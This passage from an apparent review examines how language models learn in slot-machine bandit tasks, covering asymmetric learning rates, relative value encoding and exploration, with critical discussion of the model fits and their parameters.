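A model with one confirmatory and one disconfirmatory learning rate had an average posterior probability of 0.92 when compared with the four-rate model, and its confirmatory rate was higher. Schubert and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, give more weight to evidence that confirms their past decisions.

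### When someone else makes the choice

The third task tested whether the asymmetry depends on the player having made the choice. It had 12 casinos with the same kinds of machines, and showed only the outcome of the machine played. Six casinos were ordinary, with 40 choices each. The other six had 80 trials each, and on half of these the prompt reported a play by "someone else" and its outcome. The other player used both machines equally often. Claude again completed 24 runs.

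Claude made use of the other player's results and missed less reward in the mixed casinos than in the ordinary ones. For its own choices in the mixed casinos, the fitted learning rates were 0.35 for wins and 0.08 for losses. The other player's wins and losses could share a single rate. This three-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.77 when compared with a four-rate model that gave them separate rates. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears without agency, meaning control over the choice.

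The evidence for equal rates is weaker than the evidence for unequal ones, because BIC penalises the extra rate and can favour the three-rate model even when the two rates differ. With 240 free choices per run, the three-rate model's probability would be about 0.94 if the fourth rate did not improve the fit at all. The average probability was well below that, so the fourth rate must have improved the fit in some runs.

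The prompt also stated that the other player's rewards would not count towards Claude's total, so the outcomes differed in who kept the points as well as who made the choice. A prompt that assigns Claude a machine but lets it keep the points would separate the two. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* (2019) found that people had higher learning rates after free choices than after instructed ones, which supports some role for choice itself.

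### Small transformers trained only for reward

A language model might have picked up human habits from the text it was trained on. To study learning without that influence, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, networks with the same basic architecture as language models, only on the casino tasks. For each training episode, a program drew every machine's payout probability at random between 0 and 1. On each trial, the network received its previous choice and reward as input and chose a machine. After the episode, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase future rewards. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because the network learns over many episodes how to learn within one.

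After training, Schubert and colleagues froze the weights, so that the networks, like Claude, could learn only from the sequence of choices and outcomes. The networks earned more than either Claude or people. Fits to their choices produced the same three results: a higher learning rate for wins than for losses on the chosen machine, a higher rate for losses than for wins on the unchosen machine, and a single rate for both when someone else made the choice. The pattern can therefore arise without training on human text.

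Earlier research had shown that networks trained this way come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour, meaning the best use of the available evidence given how the tasks are generated. Schubert and colleagues argue that if near-optimal networks have unequal learning rates, the optimism "may not be a bias after all". This argument holds only if unequal rates help in these tasks and the fitted rates reflect how the networks learn.

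### When unequal rates help and when they hurt

Cazé and van der Meer showed in 2013 that a learner can earn more by getting the values wrong. A noisy chooser picks the better machine more reliably when the difference between the two estimated values is larger, and unequal learning rates can increase that difference. Whether they do depends on how often the machines pay, as the formula for the long-run value shows:

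| Payout probabilities | Difference with equal rates | α⁺ four times α⁻ | α⁻ four times α⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Optimism helps a learner distinguish two poor machines because it raises the estimated value of the better one more. With two good machines, it pushes both estimates close to 1 and shrinks the difference between them, so pessimism works better.

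In Schubert and colleagues' first task, one machine is better than the other only in casinos where the payout probabilities are 25% and 75%. In those casinos, unequal learning rates in either direction reduce the difference between the machines' learned values. With Claude's fitted rates, it falls from 0.50 to 0.22. The transformers' training tasks do not favour optimism on these grounds either. For two payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average difference is 0.33 with equal rates and 0.28 when one rate is four times the other.

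These are long-run values, though, and the player's estimates may never reach them in 24 visits to a casino. *Three heads are better than two* (2021) raises the same concern about Cazé and van der Meer's proof, which covers only the long run. The estimated value of a rarely chosen machine also stays close to its starting point, so optimism may not have time to inflate it. Optimism might therefore help early in a task, but that doesn't follow from the long-run argument.

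The case for a confirmation bias under full feedback is stronger. *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) simulates learners with separate confirmatory and disconfirmatory learning rates on 45 pairs of payout probabilities. When choices were noisy, learners with a higher confirmatory rate earned more than those with the best single rate. This held whether the probabilities stayed fixed, swapped between machines once or three times, or drifted.

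They also compared the biased learner with one that averages all past rewards, which is the best method when the machines are stable and the player always picks the higher value. Without noise, averaging earned about 0.2% more. As choices became noisier, at inverse temperatures of 10, 5 and 3.3, the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. The advantage shrinks again when choices are almost random, because no learning method helps then.

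Too much bias can leave the learner stuck with the worse machine. In one example, the machines paid 65% and 35% of the time. Learning rates of 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.15 for bad ones produced more correct choices than equal rates of 0.25, even though the better machine's estimated value settled near 0.8, above its true value of 0.65. With rates of 0.45 and 0.05, some simulated learners came to value the worse machine more highly, and choosing it again strengthened the error.

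For a player without choice noise, their equations give the ratio of confirmatory to disconfirmatory rate above which such a false belief can sustain itself:

critical ratio = √[(1/p_worse − 1) / (1/p_better − 1)]

For machines that pay 65% and 35%, the critical ratio is about 1.9. Noise raises it, to about 2.2 if the player picks the lower-valued machine on 10% of trials and to 3.0 at 20%, because occasional choices of the other machine weaken the false belief. A player can get stuck with less bias when the two machines are more similar.

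Both the benefit and the protection therefore depend on noisy choices. Schubert and colleagues sampled Claude at temperature zero, so the argument about people does not directly apply to it. In practice, Claude missed little reward in the full-feedback casinos and probably seldom got stuck for long.

Optimism would hurt a player in a task where a good machine turns bad and the player sees only the chosen machine's outcomes. Suppose a player with Claude's fitted learning rates has settled on a machine that pays 75% of the time, and its payout rate drops to 25%. The player's estimate of the machine's value would fall from about 0.96 to an average of 0.74. The player would have little reason to switch, because that is still well above the 0.5 estimate for an untried machine.

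Schubert and colleagues left open whether language models stay optimistic when optimism reduces their reward. Their third task could provide some evidence, because half its casinos have machines that pay out 90% and 60% of the time. With learning rates of 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones, the long-run difference between the machines' learned values falls from 0.30 to 0.11. Fitting the choices in these casinos separately would show whether the asymmetry persists where it makes the machines harder to tell apart.

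Human studies give reasons to expect either result. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* analysed each condition separately and found the asymmetry in all of them. But in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, Pulcu and Browning (2017) varied how informative good and bad outcomes were, and people raised their learning rate for whichever type was more informative.

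### How an unbiased learner can look biased

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might produce the pattern they found, but add that no experiments on people had yet supported such an alternative. Several studies of human learning now show how one could work.

*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted constant learning rates to simulated players that used Bayesian inference and made the best possible choices. The fitted rates were unequal even though these players treated wins and losses alike. This happened because a Bayesian learner changes its estimate less as evidence accumulates. If it initially considers all payout probabilities equally likely, the first outcome moves its estimate by a third of the prediction error and the tenth by a twelfth.

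A model with constant learning rates cannot represent this slowdown. Late in a run, the player stays with a machine it knows well even after a loss, which the model can fit only with a low α⁻. Staying after a late win is compatible with almost any α⁺, so it does not lower the estimate of α⁺ in the same way. This probably explains the asymmetry.

If the small transformers are close to Bayes-optimal, as Schubert and colleagues argue, their unequal learning rates provide little evidence that asymmetric learning is rational, because a two-rate fit can also produce unequal rates for an unbiased optimal learner. The fit may be similarly misleading for a language model that bases its choices on total wins and losses. A direct test would add a model with one declining learning rate to the comparison.

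The assumed starting value also affects the fitted learning rates. In people, *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* (2023) found no significant difference between the two rates when the starting value was fixed, but a clearly higher rate for bad outcomes when each participant's starting value was estimated. Schubert and colleagues fixed the starting value at the average reward, but a prompt about slot machines might give a language model a higher or lower starting value.

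A preference for particular letters could also keep Claude at one machine through a series of losses. The published version of their paper reports that Claude favoured I and U and avoided X, Y and Z, so the experimenters excluded all five, but Claude may have had milder preferences among the remaining letters. A habit of repeating choices could have the same effect, and *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) separates this habit from unequal learning rates in people. The fitted models don't account for letter preferences or repetition.

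Schubert and colleagues propose two experiments that would alter a language model's internal activity as well as fit its choices. If some units inside the model represent negative prediction errors, disabling them should make the model more optimistic. Swapping their activity with that of units for positive errors should make it pessimistic. Both depend on finding such units first.

### Evidence from newer models

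For models from 2025 and 2026, the evidence is mostly indirect. In Wang and colleagues' fits of the standard rule, average learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 when both planets gave rewards equally often and from 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. A single rate cannot show an asymmetry, but the choices may reflect one. The DeepSeek model usually stayed with its planet after a loss. A very low α⁻ would produce this behavior, but so would a habit of repeating choices. Refitting the published data with two rates and a repetition term would help distinguish these explanations.

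*OptimismBench* (2026) measures optimism in forecasts rather than in learning. It asks 16 models for the probability that a plan will succeed and, separately, the probability that it will fail, and uses the mismatch between the two answers to measure bias. Fourteen models leaned towards success, while two of Anthropic's frontier models, an Opus and a Sonnet, leaned towards failure. This does not contradict the results for Claude v1.3, because a model can make pessimistic forecasts and still learn more from wins than from losses. It does show that the direction of a bias can differ between developers, so the learning rates of an early Claude model are a poor guide to those of its successors.

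## Valuing a reward by comparison with the alternative

People generally seem to value a payout more if the alternative paid less, and less if it paid more. Psychologists call this relative value encoding, and experiments have found similar biases in rodents, birds and bumblebees. Unequal learning rates do not capture this effect. They change how far a reward moves an option's value, but a payout of 18 dollars still counts as 18 dollars whatever the other machine paid.

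### Eight machines in four pairs

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in language models by adapting an experiment on people. The task has eight slot machines, which appear in four fixed pairs during the learning phase. The prompt lists what both machines in a pair paid in each round. The average payouts in the four pairs are $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Individual payouts have a standard deviation of $1. A transfer test then presents all 28 possible pairings without feedback.

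Some of the new pairings set the better machine of a poor pair against the worse machine of a richer pair. For example, the $18 machine paid more than its original partner in almost every round, while the $21 machine almost always paid less than its own. A player who remembers only which machine usually paid more than its partner will wrongly choose the $18 machine. Six of the 28 pairings contain this conflict between how a machine compared with its partner and how much it pays.

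In their later and larger study, Hayes and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula for the value v of a single reward:

v = (1 − ω) · x_ABS + ω · x_REL

The absolute term, x_ABS, rescales the reward to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far in the whole task. The relative term, x_REL, does the same using only the rewards of the current round. With two machines, the higher payout therefore scores 1 and the lower scores 0, however small the difference. The weight ω mixes the two terms into v, which is purely absolute when ω is 0 and purely relative when ω is 1. The delta rule then uses v instead of the raw reward.

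The table shows the values a player would learn with ω = 0.26, taking 15 and 36 dollars as the ends of the scale and ignoring the random variation in payouts.

| Machine | Usual result against its partner | Absolute value | Learned value with ω = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | loses | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $18 | wins | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| $21 | loses | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| $24 | wins | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| $27 | loses | 0.57 | 0.42 |
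| $30 | wins | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| $33 | loses | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| $36 | wins | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within the poorest pair, relative encoding widens the gap between the machines from 0.14 to 0.37. At an inverse temperature of 5, this raises the chance of picking the better one from 67% to 86%. Relative encoding also makes the player prefer the $18 machine to the $21 machine, with a probability of about 68%, but not to the $27 machine. On this scale, a machine that usually won is valued above one that usually lost but pays d dollars more only if ω is above d/(21 + d). This threshold is 0.125 for a difference of $3, 0.30 for $9 and 0.42 for $15.

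### Rewording the list of outcomes

The first study tested four models in December 2023 and January 2024. Hayes and colleagues analysed the transfer choices of only GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama 2, because the other two models did not learn the trained pairs well enough. By the fifth and last round with each pair, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time, but in the transfer test it chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine in only 17% of runs. Llama 2 was at chance on that pairing.

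Four changes to the prompt were then tested. The first had the model rate its feelings about each machine before choosing, and the second had it estimate each machine's payout in dollars. The third added the difference between the two payouts to every line of the list, for example that one machine paid 4 dollars more than the other. The fourth put each payout on its own line without a round number, so the list no longer showed which machines had appeared together. The table gives the share of correct choices, with each figure based on about 30 runs.

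| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 over $18 | Llama 2, $21 over $18 | Llama 2, $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain list | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| feelings rated first | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| payouts estimated first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| differences stated | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| one payout per line | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

The prompt listed all the payouts in every condition, so missing information cannot explain the errors. GPT-4 Turbo chose almost perfectly once it had to produce an estimate in dollars. The bias therefore arises when the model answers directly from the list, and is weak evidence of what the model can work out. The sensitivity to line breaks suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was using the layout of the text, in which the $18 machine repeatedly appears next to a smaller number.

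### Five tasks and 1,200 runs

The larger study took its five tasks from research on people. They included wins and losses, fixed and variable payouts, and up to three machines at a time. The study used two prompt wordings, the plain list and the list with stated differences. Hayes and colleagues collected 1,200 runs in March and April 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested.

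Stating the differences raised average accuracy in the learning phase from 0.746 to 0.815 but lowered it in the transfer test from 0.771 to 0.734. The drop is small because most transfer pairings contain no conflict. A more direct measure is how often a model picks the machine that usually won its original pair. In the eight-machine task, 16 of the transfer pairings set a usual winner against a usual loser. The usual winner pays more in 10 of them, so a perfect player would pick it 62.5% of the time. The language models picked it 72% of the time with the plain list and 93% of the time with stated differences.

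By this measure, the plain list produced a significant bias in two of the five tasks, and stated differences produced a significant bias in four. The fifth task could not have shown the bias because it had no pairings in which the usual winner gave the smaller reward.

GPT-4 showed the strongest bias overall but also had the highest transfer accuracy, at 0.847. Both can be true because random errors make the bias harder to detect. A model that guessed would pick the usual winner 50% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the perfect player, and so would appear unbiased. The fitted ω, which separates valuation from choice noise, was similar in all four models.

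Comparison can also mislead within a trained pair. In one task, a machine that always paid 26 dollars was paired with one that paid 27 dollars 80% of the time and 12 dollars otherwise. The second machine won most rounds but averaged only 24 dollars. The language models tended to favour such frequent winners, as people do. The formula for v predicts this because x_REL does not depend on the size of a win.

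### The fits, and one parameter doing another's work

The eight candidate models combine three binary choices. The reward's value is either purely absolute or partly relative. Confirmatory and disconfirmatory outcomes either share a learning rate or have separate ones. The two phases either share an inverse temperature or have separate ones. BIC favoured partly relative values more often than absolute ones in all but one task.

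In their 2024 preprint, Hayes and colleagues reported an average ω of 0.13 with the plain list and 0.26 with stated differences. The revised fits in the published version gave 0.11 and 0.26. The plain-list average is close to 0.125, the value at which a 3-dollar disadvantage disappears, but it covers five tasks with different reward scales. With the plain list, the learning rates averaged 0.48 for confirmatory outcomes and 0.17 for disconfirmatory ones. Stating the differences raised the weight on comparison but barely changed these rates, as one would hope if ω and the learning rates measure different things.

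They do overlap, however. The candidate with purely absolute values and two learning rates reproduced part of the bias, and the exception among the five tasks shows how. Its first pair of machines pays 1 point with probabilities of 10% and 40%, and its second pair with probabilities of 60% and 90%. Suppose a player has come to prefer the better machine in each pair. Wins are then confirmatory for the 40% machine and losses are confirmatory for the 60% machine, so those outcomes count more. With a confirmatory learning rate of 0.48 and a disconfirmatory rate of 0.17, the long-run value of the 40% machine is 0.65 and that of the 60% machine is 0.35. The 40% machine ends up with the higher value whenever the confirmatory rate is more than 1.5 times the disconfirmatory one, even without relative encoding.

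Unequal learning rates do not mimic relative encoding in the eight-machine task, because they can move a machine's estimate only within the range of its own payouts, and the payouts of the $18 and $21 machines barely overlap. To measure relative encoding, researchers should therefore use payouts that vary little around clearly different averages. Win-or-nothing machines, the usual choice in bandit studies, make it hard to tell the two explanations apart.

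The label "confirmatory" could also mislead. The prompts in the first study did not record which machine the model had chosen, and the larger study's description of outcomes listed "in a neutral fashion" suggests that it kept this format. If so, the higher learning rate would have to reflect a preference for whichever machine the earlier outcomes already favoured, rather than commitment to a past choice.

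The softmax rule adds the fitted position bias of 1.18 to β times the value of the first-named machine. Since β averaged 11.1 in the transfer test, being named first had the same effect as raising a machine's value by about 0.11. In the eight-machine task, that is roughly equivalent to two or three extra dollars of average payout, enough to cancel most of the difference between the $18 and $21 machines. The program shuffled the order on every trial, so the bias produced errors without favouring any one machine.

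### Gemma-7B before fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune chat models on human feedback, which might have introduced the bias. To check this, Hayes and colleagues gave the eight-machine task to the raw version of Gemma-7B, a small Google model, which was trained only to predict text. When the prompt stated the differences, the model picked the usual winner in 91% of the relevant transfer choices, so fine-tuning is not necessary for the bias with that prompt. With the plain list, the figure was 61%, slightly below the perfect player's 62.5%, but this result is uninformative because the model had learned little about the trained pairs.

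They also recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in the network's final layer just before it named a machine. For each unit, they ran a separate regression predicting its activity from the differences in absolute value and in relative value between the two machines on offer. Each regression covered 2,800 choices from 100 runs and used a very strict significance threshold.

| Units significantly related to | Plain list | Differences stated |
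|---|---|---|
| absolute value | 19% | 2% |
| relative value | 3% | 72% |

The regressions show that the final layer carries information about relative value, and that how much it carries depends on the wording of the list. They do not show that the network stores a value for each machine or uses these units to choose. With stated differences, Gemma-7B's answers nearly always followed relative value, so any unit that reflected the coming answer would also correlate with relative value. The 28 choices in a run also share one list of outcomes, so the 2,800 observations are not independent and the threshold is less strict than it looks. A stronger test would be to change the units' activity and see whether the choices change.

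### Rival explanations and newer models

For people, habit is now a serious alternative to relative encoding as an explanation. People choose the better machine in a pair more often, so they could prefer it in the transfer test out of habit. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) tested the two explanations against each other. Two options each paid off 70% of the time, one paired with a 50% option and the other with a 40% option. Under relative encoding, people should prefer the one paired with the 40% option. But participants saw the pair with the 50% option more often, 50 times against 30, and only 29% of them chose the option from the 40% pair when the two 70% options first appeared together. Across 15 datasets, including data from the human experiments behind two of the five tasks given to language models, a model combining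 ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices nearly always fitted best.

This form of habit cannot explain the first language-model results, because the prompts did not show the model its own choices. People and language models may share the bias for different reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that in other tasks based on experienced outcomes, the models' overall choice rates resembled people's but came from a strong reliance on recent outcomes that people did not share.

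Language models may have picked up this way of valuing rewards from human writing, since people describe payouts by comparing them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) supports this indirectly, with evidence from other biases. Language models showed much weaker loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains, when they drew on papers that reported little of it in people. Biases also shrank, but didn't vanish, when they lowered expected value. GPT-4 Turbo likewise made fewer errors as the difference in payout grew, though anything that chooses with some randomness and gives some weight to absolute value would show the same pattern.

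The closest evidence on current models comes from choices based on descriptions of a purchase, not on learned payouts. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choose between a standard and a premium product. Cues that framed the purchase as a treat more than doubled the average rate of premium choices compared with cues that framed it as a practical errand. In people, theory predicts that such cues make price matter less and quality more, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and written-out reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for dollar estimates may therefore have worked because of the specific calculation involved, and reasoning at length about a choice may not have the same effect.

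## How strictly choices follow learned values, and how models explore

Researchers tend to read a low inverse temperature β as exploration and a high one as rigidity, but either can have other causes.

### What a low inverse temperature can mean

One possible cause is noise. A player may misread a result or give an answer unrelated to the payouts. Any influence that the equations leave out also appears as noise in the fit.

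Random exploration means varying choices to learn about the options. Unlike noise, this variation should be greater early on, while later choices can still benefit, and decrease towards the end. In directed exploration, the player picks the option it knows least about. A fit with no separate term for directed exploration treats these picks as randomness whenever the lesser-known option has the lower value.

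β also depends on the player's confidence in the values. A lead of 2 points means little after one payout from each machine and more after five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use a choice rule from research on people that allows for this:

P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference in estimated value between the machines, RU is the difference in their uncertainty, TU is their combined uncertainty, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum into a probability. The study's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* gives average weights of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.88 for 45 people. With these weights and the study's payouts, the probability that a person picks a machine that is 2 points ahead would be 0.68 after one payout from each machine and 0.83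 after five from each. A softmax rule with a constant β gives the same probability in both cases, so its best-fitting β is a compromise that depends on how long the games last.

### The horizon task

In an ordinary bandit task, players see more outcomes from the machine they prefer, so they usually know less about the lower-valued machine. Choosing the lower-valued machine could therefore be random or directed exploration. The horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, separates the two by controlling what the player knows. Each game starts with four forced observations, followed by either one or six free choices. The analysis uses only the first free choice.

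| Forced observations | Choice that counts as exploration | Type |
|---|---|---|
| two from each machine | the machine with the lower average so far | random |
| one from one machine, three from the other | the machine seen only once | directed |

A player with only one free choice can't use anything it learns from exploring. A player that explores strategically should therefore make both kinds of exploratory choice more often when six choices remain, as people do.

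Binz and Schulz gave this task to GPT-3, which is long obsolete. Its choices depended somewhat on the difference in average reward, with a regression coefficient of 0.18 (standard error 0.01). But the number of remaining choices had no significant effect on how noisy its choices were (−0.02, standard error 0.02) or on how often it picked the machine it had seen less often (−0.15, standard error 0.27). It tended to pick the machine it had seen more often.

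Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 showed no directed exploration and only a rudimentary form of random exploration. The second conclusion overstates the evidence, because they sampled GPT-3 at temperature zero and the "randomness" was whatever the regression couldn't explain. GPT-3 still missed less reward per choice than people did, averaging 2.72 against 3.24, so a good score in a short task is not evidence of exploration. It made better first choices than people in the longer games, but people improved more within a game.

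### Planet X, Planet Y and the limit of 5

Wang and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. The table shows the models' behaviour at the strictest sampling setting in two conditions: both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, or one did so 75% of the time and the other 25%.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
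|---|---|---|---|
| switched after a loss, equal planets | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet, equal planets | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| switched after a loss, one planet better | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| chose the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Averages across runs hide this persistence. In a comparable task, people split their choices 49% to 51% on average, with a spread of 0.18 between participants. At one setting, DeepSeek's model averaged an exactly even split, but the spread between runs was 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would result if each run chose only one planet.

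The persistence reduced rewards only slightly. When the planets were equally good, any split of choices would earn the same on average. When one planet was better, Gemini-2.5 earned 74 rewards per run and GPT-4.1 earned 73, compared with 75 for always choosing the better planet.

Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in most of the four combinations of sampling temperature and top-p they tested. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The settings were a temperature of 0 with a top-p of 0.5, 1 with 0.5, 1 with 1, and 2 with 1. The first two are nearly equivalent. If a model answers only X or Y, the more likely letter has a probability of at least 50%, so a top-p of 0.5 removes the other letter at any temperature. Only the last two settings therefore added any real randomness.

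In the fits, average learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.33, and β was almost always at its imposed limit of 5. How strictly choices follow learned values at that limit depends on how the researchers recorded a win. The prompt mentions 100 gold coins, but they don't state whether the fit used 100 or 1. The results for Gemini-2.5 at a sampling temperature of 2 strongly suggest it was 1. In that condition, β was 0.93 and Gemini left a planet after 32% of wins. If wins counted as 100, that β would make choices nearly deterministic, and the fitted model would almost never leave a planet right after a win. If wins counted as 1, the fitted model would choose the better planet about 61% of the time, close to the actual 65%.

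With wins recorded as 1, a β of 5 is too low for all three language models at the strictest setting, as the earlier calculation showed for DeepSeek's. With equal planets, the fitted model would switch after at least 24% of losses, but the language models switched after only 3% to 9%. Matching those rates would take a β of at least 15 for DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 and at least 10 for GPT-4.1.

Wang and colleagues write that the ceiling "reflects genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". They later suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices, a term for lapses and invalid answers, or sensitivity to uncertainty, to find out whether the ceiling reflects true determinism or a misspecified model. The later statement is safer, because the choices were regular but the fit doesn't establish that they followed learned values. A very high β could keep the language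 model choosing one planet, because in this fit a planet that has given a reward once always keeps a higher value than an untried one. A strong repetition bias would produce the same runs. To separate the two explanations, one could look at runs where both planets have given rewards and the current planet's learned value then drops below the other's, since only repetition bias predicts that the language model stays.

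The limit also helps explain why the learning rate was so much more reliable than β. Wang and colleagues measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the estimates that reflects consistent differences rather than error. They attribute the near-zero correlations for β to the limit, because estimates that are all about 5 leave no differences to measure. But when β is fixed at the limit, only the learning rate can vary to fit differences between runs, whatever caused them. The reliability of the learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the language models differ in how fast they learn.

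### Estimates above the limit

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, suggests that 5 was too low. In its task, the better planet changes repeatedly over 250 trials, and each visit wins or loses 100 coins. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each completed 200 runs with a fixed order of changes and 200 with a random order. Five of the six estimates of β were above 5, and the highest was 8.5, for Gemini-3-Flash. The fit used +1 for wins and −1 for losses, which are twice as far apart as 1 and 0, so 8.5 corresponds to about 17 when wins are recorded as 1 and losses as 0.

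The estimate for people was only 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. This doesn't necessarily mean that language models follow their values far more strictly, because people also had a higher learning rate for wins, at 0.94 compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.2 in the random order. The reaction to a first win is set by the product of the two parameters. That product is 1.24 for people and 1.28 for GPT-5.2, so both fitted models repeat the choice with a probability of about 0.78. They differ mainly in how long older outcomes continue to matter.

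β also changed when the researchers altered another part of the equations. They added a parameter that moves the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction to the outcome, and DeepSeek-V3.2's β in the random order fell from 7.5 to 2.5. Wang and colleagues are more cautious in this paper than in the March one, calling the parameters "model-implied process descriptors rather than literal psychological constants".

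### People and language models, with and without thinking

Zhang and colleagues measured exploration with separate terms for uncertainty and repetition. Their softmax rule is

P(k) ∝ exp(β(Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k))

Q_k is the estimated value of machine k, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R_k is 1 if the player chose k last time and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty bonus φ measures directed exploration, ρ measures repetition, and a lower β is meant to indicate more random exploration.

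They compared people and language models on two tasks. In the first, 45 people recruited online had played 20 games of ten rounds, each with two new machines whose average payouts stayed fixed. In the second, 31 men, mostly students, had played 300 rounds with four machines whose average payouts drifted. Each language model played 300 of the short games and 15 of the long ones. In the prompt, they told the model that it was "a real human agent".

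To vary thinking, the researchers used two prompts with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one, the model had to answer with only a number, and in the other, it could think out loud first. For the reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can write out a chain of thought before answering, the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed the thinking setting. The main experiments ran between March and August 2025, so these models are no longer current.

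In the table, the first figure in each pair is for less or no thinking, and the second is for more thinking. The parameters come from the two-machine games. The last column gives the reward missed over 300 rounds with four machines.

| Player | β | Uncertainty bonus φ | Reward missed, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
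| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1,509 |

These values of β look small because the rewards are in points, with differences of 10 or more between machines. In the two-machine games, thinking moved β closer to the human value in all five comparisons. It also raised the uncertainty bonus in all five, which brought three models closer to the human value, but DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini overshot it.

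A single choice illustrates the size of the change. Suppose a player's first machine pays 5 points and the other is untried. With the parameters fitted to people, the rule gives about a 70% chance of trying the other machine. With those fitted to Gemini-2.5-Flash, the chance is 34% without thinking and 78% with thinking.

Thinking out loud also changed how some models used uncertainty. In the rule with the three weights, people relied mostly on the difference in value adjusted for uncertainty, which had a weight of 0.88. DeepSeek-V3 relied on the raw difference when it answered directly, but came close to the human pattern when it thought out loud, with a weight of 0.64 on the difference adjusted for uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when it thought out loud.

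More exploration did not always increase reward. Thinking helped every model in the long task, but in three of the five comparisons it increased the reward missed in the ten-round games, which leave little time to use new information. Changing the sampling temperature of the three non-reasoning models did not systematically change their parameters, so more varied text output doesn't explain the effect of thinking.

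### Checking the exploration terms on known algorithms

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the parameters are meaningful for non-human players by fitting them to the choices of standard bandit algorithms. One of these, epsilon-greedy, chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise picks the machine with the best average so far. As the random share rose from 0 to 90%, β fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01, so the fit can detect changes in this kind of random exploration.

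The fitted uncertainty bonus, φ, was less reliable. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) explores by adding a bonus to machines it has tried less often. With two machines and 300 rounds, its fitted φ ranged from 0.67 to 1.78, depending on the size of that built-in bonus. But the purely greedy algorithm, which never explores after trying each machine once, had a φ of 3.25, probably because it had to try the second machine once and the fit counts a switch to an untried machine as directed exploration. When 90% of choices were random, φ was 27. A high φ alone therefore doesn't establish directed exploration.

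A negative φ doesn't rule out directed exploration either. With four machines, people had a φ of 0.88, while all 11 combinations of language model and thinking condition had values between −2.5 and −10.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively, but the online appendix reports a φ of −10 for UCB in the same task. The fitted rule assumes that a player becomes less certain about a machine the longer it goes unplayed, because the payouts drift. UCB treats payouts as fixed, so it doesn't return to machines to check for drift. A negative φ may likewise mean that a language model didn't allow for drift. The prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but didn't explain that the averages would change.

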